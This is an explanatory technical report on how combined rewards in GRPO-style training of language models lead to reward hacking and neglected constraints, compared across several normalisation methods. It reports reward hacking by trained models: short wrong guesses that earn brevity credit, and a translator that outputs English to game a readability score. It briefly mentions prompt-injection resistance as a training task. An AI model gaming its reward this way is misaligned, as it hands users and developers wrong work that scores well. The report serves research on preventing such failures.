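# Reward hacking and neglected constraints when language models are trained on several rewards

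## How several rewards become one training signal

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and then to imitate example answers. Many developers add a third stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score often combines several rewards. For example, the developer of a maths assistant wants correct answers, but may also want them to be short, in a fixed format, in the user's language and free of certain kinds of content. Each of these goals can become a separate reward.

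When a language model is trained on several rewards, the rewards compete. Training tends to push some to their maximum while others stall or get worse. The neglected reward can be the one for correctness, or for a rule the developer wanted the model to follow without exception. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. Much of the disagreement is about the arithmetic that combines the scores into a single training signal.

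### Sampling, scoring, reinforcing

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole response. So the model in training is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$, a prompt $x$ and model parameters $\theta$. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward:

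$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)]$$

Nobody can add up all possible responses, so training works from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the methods now in use back to one identity, already present in the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

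The training algorithm samples a response, computes which change to the parameters would make that response more probable, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward.

Raw rewards are a noisy training signal. If they are all positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and better responses gain only because their push is larger. Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this without changing the expected gradient, because probabilities always sum to one and a constant push on all responses cancels out. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response scored than the policy's usual response to that prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

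The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict it, usually one of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on a maths model from the company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. GRPO samples a *group* of responses to the same prompt (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath runs) and compares them with one another. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

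$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. Every token in the response receives the same $A_i$. Two safeguards go with the formula: a limit on how much the objective credits any one change in a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which many later recipes leave out.

GRPO therefore compares responses only within a group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO runs often sample far more responses per prompt than other methods do. If all the responses in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

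The division by $s$ is contentious. For a reward that is simply right or wrong, with a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When one answer in 64 is right, that comes to 0.12, and dividing by it makes every push about eight times larger; when half are right, only twice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a bias towards questions that are very hard or very easy. They find another in GRPO's loss, which averages over the tokens of each response, so that a long wrong answer loses less probability per token than a short wrong one. They argue that this helps to explain why wrong answers grow longer in the course of training. Their variant, Dr.GRPO, drops both divisions and keeps the plain difference:

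$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation. Under simplifying assumptions, such as one correct answer per question, they prove that the spread of rewards on a prompt bounds how sharply the objective curves there, so dividing by it gives each prompt a suitable step size. In their experiments, this per-prompt scaling beat the alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. Their proofs cover a single right-or-wrong reward, whereas this report concerns training on several rewards.

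Model builders also use different versions of GRPO. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, describes a version that subtracts the group mean and then normalises over a whole minibatch of prompts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training runs on an Nvidia model that subtract the group mean without normalising.

### Adding the scores

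All these formulas take one reward per response. With several *reward components*, the usual step is to add them up beforehand. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), a paper on shortening a model's reasoning, writes the sum for correctness, length and format like this:

$$R = \lambda_c R_{\text{correct}} + \lambda_\ell R_{\text{length}} + \lambda_f R_{\text{format}}$$

This is a *weighted sum*, with one weight $\lambda$ for each component. Here correctness is the *primary reward*, the component that measures what the designer mainly wants. Length and format are *auxiliary rewards*, which shape how the model does the task.

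Magistral's reward is weighted carefully, so that bonuses for format and language cannot make up for a wrong answer. A response in the wrong format scores 0 and is not graded further. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct answer earns another 0.9. A response that runs close to the length limit loses up to 0.1. To stop the model from mixing English, Chinese and Russian in one chain of thought, Mistral added 0.1 for responses where a language classifier finds the problem, the reasoning and the answer all in the same language. A wrong answer can therefore score at most 0.2, while a correct answer in the right format scores at least 0.9. Mistral reports that the model then followed the user's language closely, with little code-switching, and kept its reasoning performance.

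Other recipes leave a smaller margin between correctness and the other rewards. *OmniVChat* (2026), which trains models for spoken audio-visual dialogue, gives correctness a weight of 1, format 0.5, style 0.5 and efficiency 0.1, for a maximum of 2.1. A reply that meets none of the correctness criteria can still earn 1.0 from format and style, as much as full marks for correctness alone. The format reward may matter less than its weight suggests, because it equals one for any non-empty reply without thinking tags, and a component with the same score for every response in a group cancels out when the training method subtracts the group mean. A component's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary among the sampled responses.

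This is one reason why weights are a poor way to control the balance between rewards. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that performance does not vary linearly with the weights, and that a designer who wants a different balance has to train again from scratch. Developers still use them. Shen and colleagues list QwQ, Kimi k1.5 and GLM-4.5V as three more released models with combined rewards. Kimi k1.5 adds a length reward with an explicit weight, and GLM-4.5V's developers found that a weak reward for one capability could disrupt training in the others.

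### Preferences, strict constraints and tolerated rates

A weighted sum of rewards sets an exchange rate between them. *OmniSapiens* (2026), a paper on a model that interprets social behaviour, gives the task a weight of 0.8 and the format 0.2, and adds a scaled penalty for excessive length. Ignoring the length penalty, a policy that gets the format right on five more responses but the answer wrong on one more gains 1.0 and loses 0.8, so its total reward rises. This is how a *soft preference*, something the designer is willing to trade, should work, though the rate is open to dispute.

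A *strict constraint* is a requirement that must hold in every response, such as never deleting a user's files without being asked. No gain on other rewards can make up for a violation, and a weighted sum cannot express this. A larger weight increases the penalty for each violation, but the policy can still get a higher total by violating the constraint slightly more often if it gains enough on the other rewards.

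The Nemotron runs treat the two differently. In their tool-use tasks the reward is the share of required criteria that the response meets, minus a term for any forbidden content. That is the soft treatment. If the response breaks a prohibition on changing the state of its environment, or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the whole score is replaced by

$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

Here $c$ is the share of criteria met. Even a response that meets all of them then scores 0, the same as one that did nothing useful and no harm. An attempt to reach the environment's backend or to inject instructions scores a fixed −0.25.

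This means a response ordinarily cannot make up for breaking the rule by meeting other criteria. But training still compares each response's score with the group mean. If every response in a group breaks the rule and one meets more criteria than the rest, its score is negative but above the mean. Its advantage is therefore positive, and the update makes that rule-breaking response more likely.

Designers can also state a *target violation rate*, a ceiling on how often the policy may break a rule:

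$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,y \text{ breaks the rule}\,] \le d$$

With $d = 0.01$, a violation rate of up to 1% is acceptable. Once the policy is under this ceiling, reducing violations further brings no benefit, whereas with a soft preference every improvement counts. A strict constraint has $d = 0$. People often say "constraint" for any of the three, so a method that holds violations near 1% may count as a success or a failure depending on which one the designer meant.

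### Four answers to one question

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which was asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. When trained on correctness alone, the model works through the problem in 205 tokens and gives the right answer, 4. When trained on correctness plus a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens, it wrongly answers "1" in eight tokens.

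A single update shows how that can happen. A group of four answers to the question might contain the 205-token solution, two short wrong guesses and a long wrong attempt. Adding each answer's correctness and brevity scores with equal weight gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage, using the sum | Advantage, using correctness only |
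|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

The two guesses each earn as much credit as the solution, so two thirds of the positive credit goes to wrong answers. Without the brevity reward, the solution would have received three times as much credit and both guesses would have received negative credit. These figures divide by the group size inside the standard deviation, as Shen and colleagues do; dividing by one less gives 0.5 and −1.5. Dr.GRPO gives the first three answers 0.25 and the last −0.75, so the solution and the guesses still tie.

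GRPO's averaging over the tokens in each response favors guesses even more. With equal advantages, each token of an eight-token guess gets about 26 times the weight of a token in the 205-token solution. After the update, the policy produces more guesses, so the next group contains more of them and the bias toward guessing grows.

Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 would help with this group, giving the solution an advantage of 1.72 and each guess −0.48. But this group includes a correct answer, and on a hard question there may be none.

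### When the sum rises and the goal falls

The usual name for this kind of failure is *reward hacking*: a rise in the measured reward that comes with a fall in what the reward was supposed to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the proxy, the reward that training optimises, from the true reward, the one the designer cares about. With $J_{\text{proxy}}$ and $J_{\text{true}}$ for a policy's expected reward under each, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

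$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward can rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, though the owner would prefer the second. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two policies, even though it ignores the kitchen. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but it is not obvious in advance when it will be.

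Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all randomised policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A language model is a randomised policy, so almost any weighted sum is hackable with respect to almost any goal. Hackability in this sense means that hacking is possible, and whether training actually leads to the bad policy is an empirical question. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and proposes that hacking has occurred when the true reward ends up below a set threshold. That is closer to how people use the term, but the threshold has to be justified.

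Li and colleagues extend the definition to several rewards by treating the combined reward as the proxy. They use the term *multi-reward hacking* for cases where the policies that maximise the combined reward do worse on the true reward than some other policy would. Even when a correctness check and a length check are both perfectly accurate, adding them together can produce a reward that favours the wrong policy.

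Qwen3-4B was trained on maths problems with equal weight on rewards for correctness and brevity. On problems it had not trained on, at least one of four attempts was correct 22.0% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the same model trained on correctness alone. Its average answer was nine tokens long instead of 310. Training with Dr.GRPO gave nearly the same result, at 21.2% and nine tokens.

How bad this is depends on the comparison. The 4B model scored 0.076 before training, so the combined reward did improve it, by about a quarter as much as correctness alone did. The 1.7B model did not improve, starting at 0.140 and finishing at 0.138. The share of responses that were both correct and short was higher for the 4B model trained on the sum (0.207) than for the one trained on correctness alone (0.118), so a designer who cared only about that share would prefer the model trained on the sum.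 Li and colleagues reply that these responses are lucky guesses by a model that no longer works through the problems. That seems right, and it also shows that calling a result reward hacking always presupposes a true goal that somebody has to state.

The problem also occurs outside controlled experiments with synthetic rewards. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward rises and the evaluation score drops, Verma's first advice is to check the reward's components.

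Researchers offer five explanations for such results. First, the components may differ in scale, so that the one whose scores vary most within a group dominates the advantage. *GDPO* (2026) addresses this by normalising each component separately, centring and scaling it within the group before adding them. Second, the components may differ in difficulty, so that the policy learns to get whichever reward is easiest. Li and colleagues address this with gating, which gives the auxiliary reward only when the primary one is satisfied. Third, a strict constraint may not belong in a sum and may need a threshold with a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while violations exceed the limit and falls otherwise. Fourth, the right weights may change during training, as one component reaches its ceiling while another has barely improved. Fifth, the rewards themselves may be flawed, and changing the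 weights does not stop a checker from accepting wrong answers.

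## The view that unequal scales cause the imbalance

According to the first of these explanations, a policy neglects a reward because the advantage formula gives that reward almost no weight, whatever coefficient the designer assigned it.

Take one group of responses and write each reward component as its group mean plus its standard deviation times a standardised score, $r_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k z_k$. Adding the components gives

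$$\sum_k r_k = \sum_k \mu_k + \sum_k \sigma_k z_k$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the first term and leaves a sum of standardised scores, each weighted by its component's standard deviation. A score that varies over ten points therefore counts for far more than one that varies over half a point, and often nobody chose that ratio. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this derivation to explain trouble in training LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on a mixture of pass-or-fail checks, fractional scores and continuous ones.

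### Spread as a hidden weight

An earlier paper made the same point as a theorem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, ask how strongly GRPO's advantage correlates with each reward component. For a very large group, the answer is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$, $\sigma$ that of the total, and $X_i$ the sum of the component's covariances with the others. The proof takes a few lines. The advantage is the centred total divided by $\sigma$, so its covariance with $R_i$ is $(\sigma_i^2 + X_i)/\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ turns that into a correlation. If the components are uncorrelated, the formula shrinks to $\sigma_i/\sigma$.

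Ichihara and colleagues simulate two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, so the advantage correlates with the first reward at 0.20 and with the second at 0.98. Training on that advantage is nearly the same as training on the second reward alone. Dr.GRPO, which skips the division by $\sigma$, has the same problem, because dividing every advantage by the same number doesn't change the correlations.

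Their remedy, MO-GRPO, is separate normalisation:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \bar R_i}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar R_i$ and $s_i$ are the group mean and standard deviation of component $i$. Every component now has the same spread, and if the $K$ components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three. If two rewards have correlation $\rho$ with each other, the general formula gives both a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, which falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches $-1$.

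The paper's example, which has three responses and two rewards, contains a small error. It gives GRPO's advantages as −1.38, 0.43 and 0.95, which do not follow from the mean of 0.61 and standard deviation of 0.29 printed beside them. The correct values are in the table.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum | GRPO advantage | After separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.26 | −0.30 |
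| Second | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.19 | −0.16 |

The correction sharpens the contrast. GRPO ranks the third response best and treats the second as average, whereas after separate normalisation the second response is best and is the only one that training reinforces. GRPO's advantage here correlates with $R_2$ at −0.93, so training on the sum would push the second reward down. After separate normalisation, both rewards correlate with the advantage at 0.17, which is weak because the two rewards are strongly negatively correlated.

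Whether the second response is really the best depends on what the numbers mean. If both rewards were in euros, the third response would clearly be best, since moving from the second to the third gains 0.40 and loses 0.08. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show that the plain sum maximises $\sum_k w_k J_k$, while separate normalisation maximises $\sum_k (w_k/\sigma_k) J_k$, where $J_k$ is the policy's expected score on reward $k$, $w_k$ is that reward's weight, and $\sigma_k$ is computed afresh for each prompt. Neither objective is wrong in itself.

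The scale argument is strongest where the units are arbitrary, as with a neural reward model or a readability formula. Ichihara and colleagues prove that stretching or shifting any reward leaves MO-GRPO's ordering of responses unchanged but can change the ordering under GRPO and Dr.GRPO. Where a designer deliberately chose the scale, as Mistral did with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for format, normalising each reward separately discards that choice, and the designer has to restore it by weighting the normalised scores.

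### A translator that stopped translating

In the best-known case, Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned score for how closely a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Throughout training, jReadability scores varied more within each group than BLEURT scores did.

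The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B on a held-out test set. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each model's translations to those of the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Llama-3.2-3B | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
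| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO's model reached that readability score by writing English instead of Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, it returned a simplified English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. MO-GRPO's model translated the sentence and scored 0.40 and 0.69. The paraphrase therefore scored 0.12 lower on BLEURT but 0.59 higher for readability. The GRPO model still answered in Japanese a tenth of the way through training, but had switched to English by a third of the way.

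Translation into Chinese showed the same pattern. The untrained Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 14.7% of the time. This rate rose to 68.7% after GRPO and 70.7% after Dr.GRPO, but fell to 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues also tried adding a large penalty to the readability score for any output not in Chinese, which lowered the rate to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. With the penalty, GPT-4o-mini preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. The failures came from both a flaw in the readability score and a scale that made the flaw worth exploiting, and fixing either one removed most of them.

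A simpler test uses a bandit, a toy problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a noisy payoff. Ichihara and colleagues set up 50 options and three rewards, all centred on or close to the option's true value. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and the second had a negative link to the first. Over five seeds, GRPO and Dr.GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. GRPO does badly because the reward with the largest scale is mostly noise and outweighs a nearly exact one. The test shows that scale can hide information even when goals don't conflict, since the same option is best on average under all three rewards.

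MO-GRPO can leave a model's scores almost unchanged when the rewards conflict. In an instruction-following test, one reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues call staying near the starting scores the right behaviour when both rewards matter. The result is also consistent with $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, since the normalised scores of two opposed rewards largely cancel and leave the policy with little to learn from.

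### Responses that end up with the same score

The second argument against the plain sum is that it loses distinctions between responses. *GDPO*, from a team at Nvidia, gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (They are −1 and 1 if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by the group size.) A response that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as one that beats it on a single reward. If each reward is normalised separately, the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 are −1.41 and 1.41, twice those for 0 and 1.

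Some of this happens even with one reward. Whenever a group has two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same pair of advantages whatever the size of the gap between their rewards. Using several rewards adds ties within a group, like the one between the long correct solution and the short wrong guesses to the question about 46 to the power of 925. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on image captions, proves that the same thing happens with continuous rewards. If the rest of the group stays fixed, GRPO's advantage depends only on the total of a response's rewards, so any two sets of rewards with equal totals give the same advantage.

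A defender of the plain sum could reply that responses with equal totals should tie, because the designer's weights make them equally good. Separate normalisation also produces ties. Within a group it is still a weighted sum, with weights of $1/s_k$, so it ties a different set of responses. In one example in *GDPO*, three responses get 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, so each has a total of 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper states that separate normalisation gives non-zero advantages here, but the normalised scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which also add up to zero for every response. The paper's general claim that separate normalisation distinguishes between responses more finely still holds. *GDPO* counts how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and separate normalisation's lead grows steadily with the number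 of responses or rewards. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO helps only a little.

For the question about 46 to the power of 925, the solution and the two guesses had tied at 0.58. Separate normalisation gives the solution 0.73, each guess 0.42, and the long wrong attempt −1.58. The solution is now ahead, but the two guesses together still receive just over half of the positive credit.

### The tool-calling experiment

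The Nvidia team tested the idea by training models to call software tools, using two rewards with unequal scales. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and compared tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question. After normalising each reward separately, GDPO normalises the summed advantages over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Some runs failed to converge without this second step. The figures are averages over five runs, measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

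| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0% | 29.3% |
| GDPO | 80.7% | 32.8% |

GDPO does better than GRPO on both format and accuracy, but the margins are modest. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the format gain shrinks to 0.6 points (81.6% to 82.2%) and the accuracy gain to 1.7 points. If a small scale were enough to make a policy ignore a reward, GRPO should have scored much lower than 76% on format.

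GRPO with the standard deviation learned the format, while GRPO without it never did (0%). The hidden-weight argument cannot explain this difference, because both versions give each component the same relative weight within a group. The difference must come from how much each prompt counts. The standard deviation is about 0.5 in a group where only the format varies, but it can be several times that in a group where correctness varies. Dividing by it makes the updates from the two kinds of group similar in size. Without the division, groups that teach the format contribute much smaller updates than groups that teach correctness. The Nvidia team attributes the failure to unstable training, and its paper has no experiment that would separate the two explanations.

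Two other groups found that it helps to normalise each reward before adding them together. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward from voting among clusters of answers, which lies between 0 and 1, with a reward for the model's own certainty, whose size depends on the vocabulary. When the two were added before normalising, accuracy fell, and the certainty reward's share of the gradient was about ten times the other's. Ye and colleagues normalised three caption rewards separately (precision, coverage and quality of language) and report better results than with GRPO. Separate normalisation is also now easy to try. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is a single setting in TRL, a widely used training library.

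### Refinements

Later methods keep the diagnosis of unequal scales but change a different part of the formula. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from GRPO's denominator. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the pairwise covariances between its components, so a reward with a large spread dominates the denominator as well. In their example, two rewards correlate at 0.98 and a third is nearly unrelated to both, yet the third one's variance alone makes up 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

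$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m} \hat\rho_{lm}}}$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, $\bar R$ its group mean and $\hat\rho_{lm}$ the correlation between components $l$ and $m$ within the group.

CorrGRPO's numerator is still the plain sum of the rewards. Hu and colleagues show in an appendix that their advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by one positive number per group. This changes the size of each group's update but not its direction, so CorrGRPO cannot restore the influence of a component that a larger one has outweighed within a group.

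CorrGRPO nevertheless did better than separate normalisation (GDPO) on code. The reward had seven parts, with weights from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing every test. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of 228 held-out LeetCode problems at the first attempt, compared with 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. Its average score over four coding benchmarks was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. For the three smaller models, CorrGRPO's average lead over GRPO was between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

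CorrGRPO also showed gains in tool calling and agent security, where Hu and colleagues compared it only with GRPO. In the security task, an agent had to finish a user's job while resisting malicious instructions planted in tool outputs. A joint score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for Qwen3-8B. Both rewards in that task are pass-or-fail with equal weights, so their scales hardly differed. Hu and colleagues suggest that CorrGRPO helps partly because the policy keeps more of its randomness and continues exploring. If so, these results are better evidence about step size than about neglected rewards.

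Bai and colleagues object to the standard score itself. When a reward is pass-or-fail, skewed or full of ties, normalising it can make one response account for most of a group's update. Their method, Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization, sorts the responses by score, compresses the gaps between neighbours with a logarithm to limit the effect of outliers, and maps the resulting positions onto a bell curve. This is a compromise between using the raw scores and using only their order. GOPO, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, uses only the order, on the reasoning that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so a gap of 0.6 points may be meaningful in one region of their output but not in another.

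The second half of Bai and colleagues' method, *whitening*, removes overlap between rewards. Adding two rewards that rise and fall together counts the same thing twice, even if their scales match. Olaleye and colleagues found that in tool-calling runs, overlap accounted for 34% of the variance of the normalised sum with two rewards and 57% with four. Whitening multiplies the vector of normalised scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the rewards' correlation matrix, which makes the scores uncorrelated.

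Whitening can backfire badly. Suppose two rewards have weights $a > b > 0$ and correlation $\rho$. Olaleye and colleagues prove that the lighter one ends up with a *negative* weight exactly when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller effective weight turns negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a maths run with those weights, the correctness and format rewards correlated at about 0.98, which gave them effective weights of 2.94 and −2.01. The policy learned to avoid the required format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With equal weights the threshold is 1, so Bai and colleagues, who add the whitened scores with equal weight, avoid this reversal on tasks with two rewards. They report better instruction following and writing for LongCat-Flash, and roughly unchanged reasoning and coding. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling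 tests, whitening beat GDPO on training reward in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by just under 4%, but accuracy on held-out examples was slightly lower.

### Noise

The main objection to normalising is that a small spread in rewards may be mostly noise, which normalising then amplifies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write a reward as the true quality of a response plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to the same total spread as on every other prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves a related bound: all else equal, the minimum error of GRPO's gradient estimate on a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the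 rewards for that prompt.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a learned reward model, with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. It made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

The experiment used a single quality reward, but normalising several rewards separately makes the problem worse, because it gives a noisy component as much weight as the others. Suppose four responses each get a correctness score of 0 or 1 and a style score from a judge whose ratings vary randomly by a hundredth of a point. After separate normalisation, the noise in the style scores counts as much as the differences in correctness.

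| Correct | Style | GRPO advantage | After separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.99 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 0.81 | −0.99 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −1.01 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

With the plain sum, the style score hardly matters. When each reward is normalised separately, a difference of 0.02 in style outweighs the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Training then makes the first response, which is correct, less likely and reinforces the second, which is wrong. A smaller weight on style would prevent this here, but no fixed weight would prevent it on every prompt, because the standard deviation changes from group to group.

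Olaleye and colleagues point out that the effect is much milder for pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of four, such a reward has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it varies at all, so normalising rescales it by almost the same amount each time. The risk is with noisy continuous scores. One way to avoid the problem is to multiply rewards instead of adding them, because changing the units of one factor then scales every product equally and keeps their order the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiplied quality by diversity for this reason and got 55.2% on AlpacaEval, against 53.2% when they normalised the two and added them. For checkers that sometimes flip a right-or-wrong verdict, *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the flips happen and removes the resulting bias from the advantages that GRPO and Dr.GRPO compute.

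### A rule broken once in sixteen responses

A small spread can also mean that the policy almost always does the right thing, as it should with a strict constraint late in training. Suppose a response earns 1 for following a rule and 0 for breaking it, and one response in a group of 16 breaks it. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24. After normalisation, the response that broke the rule scores −3.87 and each of the other 15 scores +0.26.

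This is a heavy penalty, and it grows as violations become rarer. One violator in a group of 64 would get −7.94. Suppose half of the 16 answers are also correct, including the violator, and correctness has the same weight as the rule. With the plain sum, the violator and the wrong answers that kept the rule each total 1 and have an advantage of −0.88. With separate normalisation, the violator gets −2.87, the wrong answers that kept the rule get −0.74, and the correct answers that kept it get 1.26. Separate normalisation is clearly better for a rule that matters.

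By the measure Bai and colleagues use, though, the rule component in this group is a clear failure, because a single response carries half of the total advantage. Their remedy is designed to spread the advantage more evenly, but whether that is desirable depends on why the response is an outlier. If the response deleted a user's files, the designer wants the penalty concentrated on it. If a checker misfired, the response has received a large penalty by mistake. CorrGRPO would give a smaller penalty. If the rule is the only reward that varies in the group, the denominator is 1 and the violator gets an advantage of −0.94.

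Separate normalisation fails completely in two cases. In the first, the question is hard, only one of the 16 responses is correct, and it is also the only one that breaks the rule. Its normalised scores are +3.87 for correctness and −3.87 for the rule, and the other 15 responses get −0.26 and +0.26, so every advantage in the group is zero. The plain sum also fails, because every response totals 1.

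The second case is far more common. When no response in the group breaks the rule, or every response does, the rule contributes nothing to the update. GDPO's final normalisation over the batch does not help, because it only rescales the values already computed within each group. If a policy breaks a rule in 1% of its responses, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no violations, and only the other rewards will shape the policy in those groups. At one violation in a thousand responses, the share of groups without a violation rises to 98%. Raising the rule's weight has no effect in these groups, because the rule's contribution is zero.

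## The view that the easiest reward wins

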